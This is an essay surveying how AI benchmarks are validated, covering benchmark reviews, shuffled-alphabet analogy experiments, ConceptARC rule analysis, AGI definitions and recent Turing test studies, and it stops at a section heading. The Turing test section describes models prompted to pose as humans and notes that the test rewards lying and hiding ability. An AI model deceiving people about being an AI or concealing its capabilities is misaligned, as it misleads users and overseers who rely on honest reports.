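Benchmark authors could collect much of this evidence themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many do. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened those for relevance, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a questionnaire about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

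About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition according to the main text, but the appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make the share about 53%.

Convenience samples, which consist of items that were easy to obtain, were the only source of items for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several sources for another 27.0%. Such samples can mislead even when the items come from a good source. AIME, an American contest on the route to the olympiad, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them is therefore little evidence of how it handles large numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and just 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

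These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the best-known ones.

The reviewers mostly recorded what authors had reported, and a test may measure what its authors intended even if they never argued that it does. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the review that poor validity, or a lack of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Missing evidence does leave it uncertain whether a test is valid, which is still a serious problem when people use the test to compare products.

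Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability, including what the definition leaves out.
- Measure only that ability, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Report the limitations of any reused dataset.
- Check for contamination and keep some items private.
- Use statistics to compare models.
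- Analyse the errors.
- Explain why the score supports the claim.

Error analysis is especially useful for the olympiad score. The test is probably measuring reasoning if a system loses points through gaps in its logic, but part of the score reflects something else if it loses them by misreading notation. Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find it less clear whether it also measures "logical reasoning".

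### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection that better definitions and sampling would not resolve. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare this museum to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability in vision or language.

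Raji and colleagues start from the fact that every dataset is finite and comes from particular people in a particular place. To represent a general ability, a dataset's tasks would have to follow from a theory of that ability or from some other systematic choice. The makers of the best-known benchmarks chose much less carefully. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, which its makers narrowed down largely on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats. ImageNet's makers took their categories from a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose, and 45% of the images in an early version came from the United States. Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can capture general ability, and that adding tasks does not solve the problem. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined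 tasks, along with other methods such as systematic test suites and error analysis.

Every science infers from samples, so a benchmark isn't disqualified just because it is finite. A poll of 1,000 people can describe an electorate of 50 million if the pollster picks them at random from a list of voters, or something close to one. GLUE and ImageNet were built without such a list, so the comparison with polls supports the idea of a representative benchmark but doesn't show that these two are representative.

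Sampling from "all tasks" requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. One candidate is the work people do for pay, weighted by hours, but this omits everything people do unpaid and changes as jobs change. Another is the requests users send to AI systems, which are already recorded but probably include too few of the tasks that users assume a system can't do. A list of every task anyone could describe would be infinite, and its weights would be arbitrary. For example, if adding each pair of numbers counted as a separate task, a pocket calculator could do almost everything on the list.

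Once someone has fixed a list of tasks and their weights, ordinary statistics can estimate how often a system fails. Suppose a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random. If its failure rate were 1%, it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably lower. That is a strong result about the list, but it doesn't show that the system can do every task, and the rare failures could include the tasks that matter most.

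Raji and colleagues are right that no benchmark measures general ability independently of someone's choice of tasks. But their broader conclusion doesn't follow, because a finite test can measure ability across a stated range of tasks, and that range can be very wide.

Researchers can also generalise from theory. Physicists use theory to choose which falling objects to test, since they know that mass and shape may matter and colour doesn't. With a comparable theory of machine reasoning, researchers could draw broad conclusions from a few well-chosen problems. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation lacks an explicit nomological network, which is a theory of how abilities relate to one another and to observable behaviour.

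### Matching the evidence to the claim

Without such a theory, people can still draw narrower conclusions from existing tests. Salaudeen and colleagues build their framework on Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same olympiad score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

The framework covers content, criterion and construct validity, and adds external validity (whether a result holds in other settings) and consequential validity (whether acting on the score has good effects). The types that need the most work depend on whether a claim is about something directly measurable and, if so, whether the test measured it.

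The claim that the system will score about 90% at next year's olympiad is about exactly what the test measured, so it mainly requires that the problems cover the usual range and that conditions stay similar. The claim that the system can answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook also requires the score to predict textbook results. Testers can check that by giving many systems both the olympiad problems and the textbook questions, without deciding what reasoning is. The claim that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of human experts is about a construct, so it needs every kind of evidence.

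Salaudeen and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer from a system's olympiad score that it can answer the textbook questions because, they write, olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra. But the olympiad keeps to school mathematics, and its problems don't require linear algebra, so even this modest inference needs data. Testing the system on the textbook questions would easily provide that data, but then nobody would need the olympiad score to make the claim.

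Salaudeen and colleagues also apply the framework to GPQA, the graduate-level science test, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts far outscored skilled non-experts. This supports the claim that a high score shows an ability to answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find gaps in the evidence that a high score shows general reasoning, because nobody had compared GPQA with other reasoning tests or separated reasoning from specialist knowledge. The framework shows which evidence is missing but not how much would be enough, and they say the grades they give each claim are subjective.

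### Combining inferences from separate tests

Claims about general ability usually draw on many tests. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) examines when the results of those tests can be combined. He uses the term "projectibility" for whether the evidence justifies extending a result from the observed cases to particular unobserved ones.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that any set of observations fits more than one generalisation. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Benchmark results have the same problem. High scores in mathematics, coding and law fit the hypothesis that a system can reason about anything, but also the hypothesis that it does well on short, self-contained problems with checkable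 answers. Another exam of the same sort can't distinguish between these hypotheses, even if it covers a very different subject. A month-long project with changing requirements could, because the hypotheses predict different results there. Adding tasks to a benchmark therefore often fails to help, because the new tasks don't differ from the old ones in the respects that might matter.

People also chain results together, using one study to link a benchmark to a task and a second to link that task to a practical outcome. The chain holds only if both studies describe the task in the same way. Reynolds lists five things that must match: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. For example, a result for a bare model doesn't automatically apply to a product that adds a search engine.

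A chain can fail even when all five match. Reynolds describes AI systems that draft legal memos for lawyers to review. In an invented example, a system with a high benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts out of 100, and a system with a low score produces 40. The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If that rate applied to both systems, they would miss 1 from the high-scoring system and 4 from the low-scoring one. But suppose the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, while the high-scoring one mostly leaves out relevant cases. The lawyers might then catch 39 of the 40 defective drafts from the low-scoring system and only 6 of the 10 from the high-scoring one. They would miss 4 from the high-scoring system and 1 from the low-scoring one, the reverse of the prediction.

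In symbols, the chance that a final memo is defective, given a benchmark score B, is

P(final defect | B) = P(draft defect | B) × P(missed in review | draft defect, B).

The review study gave only P(missed in review | draft defect), the probability that lawyers miss a defect in a draft, averaged over both systems. Replacing the last term with that average is safe only if whether the lawyers miss a defect does not depend on the benchmark score.

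Legal research tools show what can go wrong when a step goes untested. Vendors had advertised the tools as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, because they searched genuine legal databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, found that two leading companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds's worked example of an audit uses constructed data, and he notes that the method still needs a trial of whether it improves evaluators' decisions, but the logical point doesn't depend on such a trial.

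Separate results can support each other without forming a chain. If an olympiad, a set of logic puzzles and a panel of experts all indicate that a system reasons well, the claim is stronger, provided the results aren't skewed by the same leaks of test material into the training data or the same scoring quirks. Direct evidence can also make the chain unnecessary. A law firm that tests a tool on a few hundred of its own reviewed memos can learn whether the tool is good enough for that work without settling whether it can reason.

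## Experiments that rule out other explanations

To treat a high score as evidence of reasoning, researchers have to rule out the other ways a system could have earned it. A benchmark run seldom does this, because it produces one score under one set of conditions, and several explanations usually fit that score. An experiment changes one condition that should affect the score differently depending on which explanation is right, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results.

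### Clever Hans

In 1904, a German horse named Hans became famous as "the first thinking animal". He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers. But Hans also performed when the trainer was absent, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

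In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether the horse Hans could really calculate or was responding to cues from the people questioning him. If Hans could calculate, it shouldn't have mattered whether the questioner knew the answer or whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Pfungst varied both conditions, and Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if their face was hidden from him. He had been reading slight changes in people's expressions to know when to stop tapping his hoof. Questioners seemed unable to control these signals, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

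Sending the trainer away had also been a control, but it ruled out only signals from the trainer. Asking Hans a thousand more sums would not have revealed how he did it, because he would have got them right.

### Methods from the study of infants and animals

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI evaluation needs more work like Pfungst's. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which summarises a lecture she gave at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, recommends methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank made a similar proposal in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023).

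One of Mitchell's examples shows how controls and replication work together. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer helpful characters. The infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up, and in another a square pushed it down. Afterwards, almost every infant reached for the triangle. In 2012, a second team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When this team varied which scene included a bounce, infants seemed to prefer the character from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes included one, they split evenly. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second team's changes might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant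 preference, so the effect that both teams had tried to explain may not exist.

Researchers can also alter a test item so that a shortcut and the real ability give different answers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation* describes a story in which a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside. Several earlier language models correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate, which suggested that they could reason about beliefs. But when the story made the bag transparent, models failed to infer that the character would expect popcorn.

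A subject can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it under the conditions of a particular test). Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers have argued that younger infants do know this, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

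Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same problem in AI. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can check whether it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here". Several fairly small models passed this kind of test but did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, which also requires understanding the question and answering in the right form. A test with these extra demands can therefore exaggerate the gap in grammatical ability between large and small models.

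A model's errors can be as informative as its successes. Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a more likely answer. This pattern fits the way developers train such models to predict the next word, and an accuracy score alone would hide it.

### The letter-string dispute

Mitchell has used these methods herself in a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*.

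In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In harder versions, the solver also had to generalise the rule, for instance to a string that ran backwards. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. GPT-3 and the students tended to make more errors on the same types of puzzle (a correlation of 0.70). The researchers concluded that large language models may already have acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

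But GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet in its usual order many times, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet, and GPT-3 did much worse. They also gave the new puzzles to people, mainly to check that the puzzles were fair.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. They created 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters changed places, and others made of symbols. They tested 263 people and three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. On puzzles that required no generalisation, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of these puzzles right on average and the best model, GPT-3, got 49%. The models had mostly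 understood the new alphabets. For example, GPT-4 was always right when asked which letter came next.

Their replication of the original experiment also weakened the claim that GPT-3 beat people. GPT-3 scored about the same as before, but the new participants, recruited online, did better on the simplest puzzles than the original students had.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered another of Webb's tests, in which the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the accuracy of people or models. Moving the blank away from the bottom-right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. So GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar symbols in this test, but its accuracy depended on the position of the blank, which should have been irrelevant.

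The original team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which language models do badly. On this view, the low scores reflected a side demand like those Hu and Frank studied. When the team let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of about 200 people. Many of its errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. If *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters works too. Such alternative rules accounted for 46% of GPT-4's errors, and for 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

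However, the version of this experiment with code also let GPT-4 reason step by step, whereas without code it had to give only its answer. That difference alone might have raised its score. The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from a group of ten puzzles, of which GPT-4 solved only the one puzzle for which it used code to measure the gap between letters.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver can find the letter after *b* in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They are right about puzzles that use neighbouring letters, and GPT-4's perfect score on their check suggests that it could find a neighbour without code. Counting is a more plausible obstacle when the rule skips a letter.

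Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty, whatever caused it. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 puzzles with one shuffled alphabet. The table adds GPT-4's 2024 results with code, calculated from the errors that Webb and colleagues list for 120 puzzles.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
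|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

Four of the five newer models beat the people in the 2024 study, who averaged 51.5% on the harder puzzles. Long and colleagues took their puzzle design from Webb's public test and used only one alphabet, so earlier exposure may have helped some models. Their puzzles also left out symbol alphabets and the generalisations that made the original test hard. Even so, the best models can clearly now handle a shuffled alphabet.

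### Correct answers with unintended rules

Altering test items exposes a shortcut only if researchers guess which alteration will break it. Researchers can also ask the system to state the rule behind each answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with coloured-grid puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) introduced ConceptARC in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* and built it around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside".

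Beger and colleagues tested three leading models of mid-2025 on 480 grids, with colours written as digits from 0 to 9. They sorted the models' rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. They did the same with rules that people had written in the earlier ConceptARC study.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids that came with the intended rule |
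|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% |
| People | 73% | 91% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave the intended rule less often. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right colour, although the numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours.

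The gap between people and models is less certain than the table suggests. The 91% figure excludes the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, since people can solve a puzzle but describe their solution badly, but the true figure could be well below 91%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the number codes.

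The team ran a better-controlled experiment on the number codes with GPT-5.2, a newer model. They gave it public ARC puzzles in the usual digits, then replaced each digit with a symbol such as & or @. In two runs on the first version of ARC, accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. Since the puzzles were otherwise identical, GPT-5.2 must have gained something from the digits. Beger and colleagues suspect that it had adapted to them through training on ARC puzzles. But models may also read rows of symbols less reliably than rows of digits. The team could check this with puzzles that have never been public in either form.

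When the puzzles used pictures in place of digits, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the rule. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini got 6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 24%. In many of these cases, the models had apparently understood the puzzle but couldn't draw the answer.

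A stated rule is only a model's report about itself. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule, which makes the reports more credible but doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. The rules also varied from run to run. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times each, the overall proportion of rules in each category was stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

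*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models differently, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles. Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of three, because a solver that has the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The model therefore seems to have mastered some rules and only part of others, though some grids may also be harder to write out. The study covered only models with downloadable weights and scored only their grids, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still rely on unintended rules.

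### Objections to these experiments

Newer models have overtaken the findings on shuffled alphabets, so nobody should cite the 2024 scores as a limit of current AI. But Lewis and Mitchell were testing a claim about GPT-3, and the success of later models doesn't make that claim true. Their method is also still useful because anyone can rerun the altered puzzles on a new system, though Mitchell complains that AI conferences undervalue such repeat work. GPT-5.2's dependence on digits shows that a newer model doesn't always remove the problem.

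Another objection is that a machine needn't solve problems the way people do. Beger and colleagues agree that unfamiliar methods can be valuable, for instance in finding patterns in protein data. But a method should be judged by whether it still works on new cases, and their data allow a rough check. o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it gave the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it gave an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. Gemini's figures were almost the same.

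The check is partly circular, because the puzzle's designers used the intended rule to decide which grid was correct. As with Goodman's "grue" emeralds, nothing in the examples makes "the middle colour" the right rule. A system that tends to infer other rules isn't necessarily reasoning badly, but it will often produce something other than what people wanted when they gave it a few examples. That is a practical failing in a system meant to handle unfamiliar tasks.

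Some of these tests may also be too hard for people. On letter-string puzzles that required three generalisations at once, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%, whichever alphabet they used. It is hard to learn much about how people and models differ from scores this low. Lewis and Mitchell also reworded some stories in a test of analogies, and accuracy fell from 78% to 70% for people and from 86% to 72% for GPT-4. With only 18 stories, they couldn't tell whether GPT-4 was more sensitive to the wording than people were. Without the human participants, they might have blamed the whole drop on the model. This is a good reason to give people every altered item too, as Hodel and West did.

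### Evidence from inside the model

In all these experiments, researchers infer a model's method from its answers, but different methods can produce the same answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its internal activity. Mondorf and colleagues recorded this activity after Qwen3.5-27B had read a puzzle's examples. They checked whether two puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar activity than two puzzles with different operations. In one of the later layers, this was true 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%, so the model's internal activity reflects something more abstract than the appearance of the grids.

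That result is only a correlation, because the model might not use this information when it answers. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this with letter-string puzzles. The researchers paired puzzles that began with the same letters but followed different rules, one moving a letter forward in the alphabet and the other moving a letter back. They then copied activity from the model's run on one puzzle into its run on the other. If copying the activity of one small part makes the model switch to the other puzzle's rule, that part helps carry the rule.

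Such an experiment could settle questions that the letter-string dispute left open, such as whether a model that solves problems with a shuffled alphabet represents "the next letter" in general or counts positions. It could also show whether a model's stated rule influenced the grid it produced. It would not show how widely a mechanism applies, so researchers would still need to look for that mechanism in other tasks. Outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading closed models because the developers don't release the weights.

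## What a claim of general intelligence must state to be testable

Researchers could test the claim that GPT-3 reasons by analogy because Webb and colleagues had tied it to particular puzzles and a particular group of students. Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, are often much less specific. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This typical claim, a composite of common arguments, leaves five questions open, even though it sounds testable.

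- Which tasks count? If the claimant picks them after seeing the scores, almost any system can pass. Someone has to fix a list of tasks, or a rule for drawing them, in advance.
- How good must the system be, and compared with whom? The average adult on Earth can't read Finnish, so a system with poor Finnish beats the average adult and loses to almost every Finn.
- What help may it have? A person who breaks a project into steps and corrects the mistakes is doing part of the work. Tools, time, cost and the number of attempts matter too, and so does whether the system must set its own goals.
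- Must it succeed at tasks for which nobody prepared it? If so, testers need to know what it trained on, or write new tasks.
- What result would show that the claim is false? As Aguilera Briones puts it, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed".

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the bar chosen before testing, and more test results won't show which bar is right. Suppose a system outperforms a well-educated adult at eight abilities out of ten and can barely manage the other two. It is AGI if the bar is to outperform the adult at most abilities, but not if the bar is to match the adult at all of them.

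Aguilera Briones checked the composite claim against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could pass only under a definition that requires high scores on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, a definition based on a profile of human abilities, and one that equates intelligence with efficient learning. Under a definition based on jobs, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence that AI could replace workers across the economy. One person did all the scoring, and newer systems might get different verdicts, but the example of the ten abilities shows that such conflicts between definitions don't depend on who does the scoring or which systems are tested.

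### The Turing test

The oldest proposal answers most of these questions. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought it absurd to settle the question by polling people on how they use the words. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

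Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the organisers of a 2014 event treated it as the pass mark and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed.

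In most modern versions of the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this design with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Some models were given a short instruction to seem human and background such as recent news. Others were also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

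The journal version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. In the repeat, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
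|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people were. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if the rate at which it is judged human is not significantly below 50%, which makes a small study easier to pass than a large one. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed in the online group, where it was judged human in 42% of 76 games, but it would have failed at the same rate over twice as many games. Its result with the persona doesn't have this weakness, because the rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

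The same caution applies to a test in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions. They expected it to do worse in Finnish because there is less training data in that language. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the model passed. But with so few games, the results are also consistent with judges being right twice as often as they are wrong.

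Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and no time limit. Interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games, so it fooled them 3% of the time. The team also ran Turing's game with a man and a woman, and interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games. By Turing's own standard, a machine would therefore have had to fool these interrogators about 57% of the time.

The model and its instructions are more likely explanations for earlier passes than the short time limits that Temtsin and colleagues suspect. In their own data, the length of a game didn't predict accuracy, and their games against the computer averaged 14 minutes, about as long as those in Jones and Bergen's repeat. Temtsin's team told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen had chosen their persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

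### What a pass establishes

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test without any reasoning. Its builders write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and gives the next line. Its replies are always sensible because the builders did all the thinking in advance. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

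Nobody could build Block's machine. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a typical conversation had four messages from each side. If the interrogator could choose from a million sensible messages at each turn, the machine would need about 10²⁴ stored replies. For the 15-minute games, with 11 messages from each side, it would need about 10⁶⁶, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block's argument is still a strong objection to defining intelligence as passing the test, because a definition has to hold for imaginary machines too. It is a much weaker objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence, since any real system that passes must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Segersven and Henttonen add that people who dismiss fluent conversation as mere mimicry underrate how much competence it takes.

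Block's machine also shows why a claim should say whether the system must handle tasks its builders did not prepare it for. They prepared the machine for every conversation up to the length limit, and it has no reply once a conversation goes past that limit.

A more practical worry is that the test rewards deception. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A system that truthfully says it is an AI fails at once, however intelligent it is. Interrogators were also among their most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it lacked some piece of knowledge. Greater ability can therefore lower a system's score unless the system hides some of what it can do.

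Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Overall, they judged ELIZA to be human 23% of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 21% of the time, although GPT-4o is far more capable. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which in 1950 may have looked much the same as intelligence.

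The result also depends on the judges. Students, who could ask each other about campus life, were harder to fool than strangers online. In the Finnish study, judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, but their judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model produced the right slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Better judges would make the test harder, but it would still test imitation.

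### Thresholds meant to be checkable

Other definitions set a level of ability. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the six levels, which start at "no AI". An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman without being AGI.

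Comparing systems with skilled adults solves the problem with Finnish, because the comparison includes only people who know the language. But Aguilera Briones notes that Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of benchmarks for their scale would need and left creating the set for later. They rated the leading chatbots of the time "emerging AGI", though we can infer little from that rating about the systems of 2026. A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats the lack of empirical grounding as a critical gap and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities to test.

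Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. This requires only typical human performance, but across the full range of these tasks. A system that proves new theorems but can't remember what a colleague told it last week would fall short of minimal AGI. It might still be "competent AGI" on Morris's scale if it did well enough on most other tasks.

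A claim of general intelligence under this definition fails if there is even one ordinary mental task that most people can do and the agent can't. Testers could give a team a few months to look for such a task, and if the team found none, the claim would deserve some confidence. Testers would first have to decide what "typically" means, perhaps nine adults in ten, and how much practice and help the people and the agent each get.

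Economic definitions are instead based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another threshold, common in forecasting, is the ability to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not employers automate them. Small differences in wording can change forecasts a great deal. In an older expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between outcomes that sound almost the same.

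These definitions address something people care about, but they measure more than ability. A mediocre system can replace workers if it is cheap, and laws that require a human may prevent even an excellent system from replacing anyone. It is also hard to show that AI could do a job without letting it try. Companies also have a stake in the answer, since an early arrival helps them raise money and a late one helps them avoid regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore wants each definition to come with a record of who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules.

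### Whether AGI is already here

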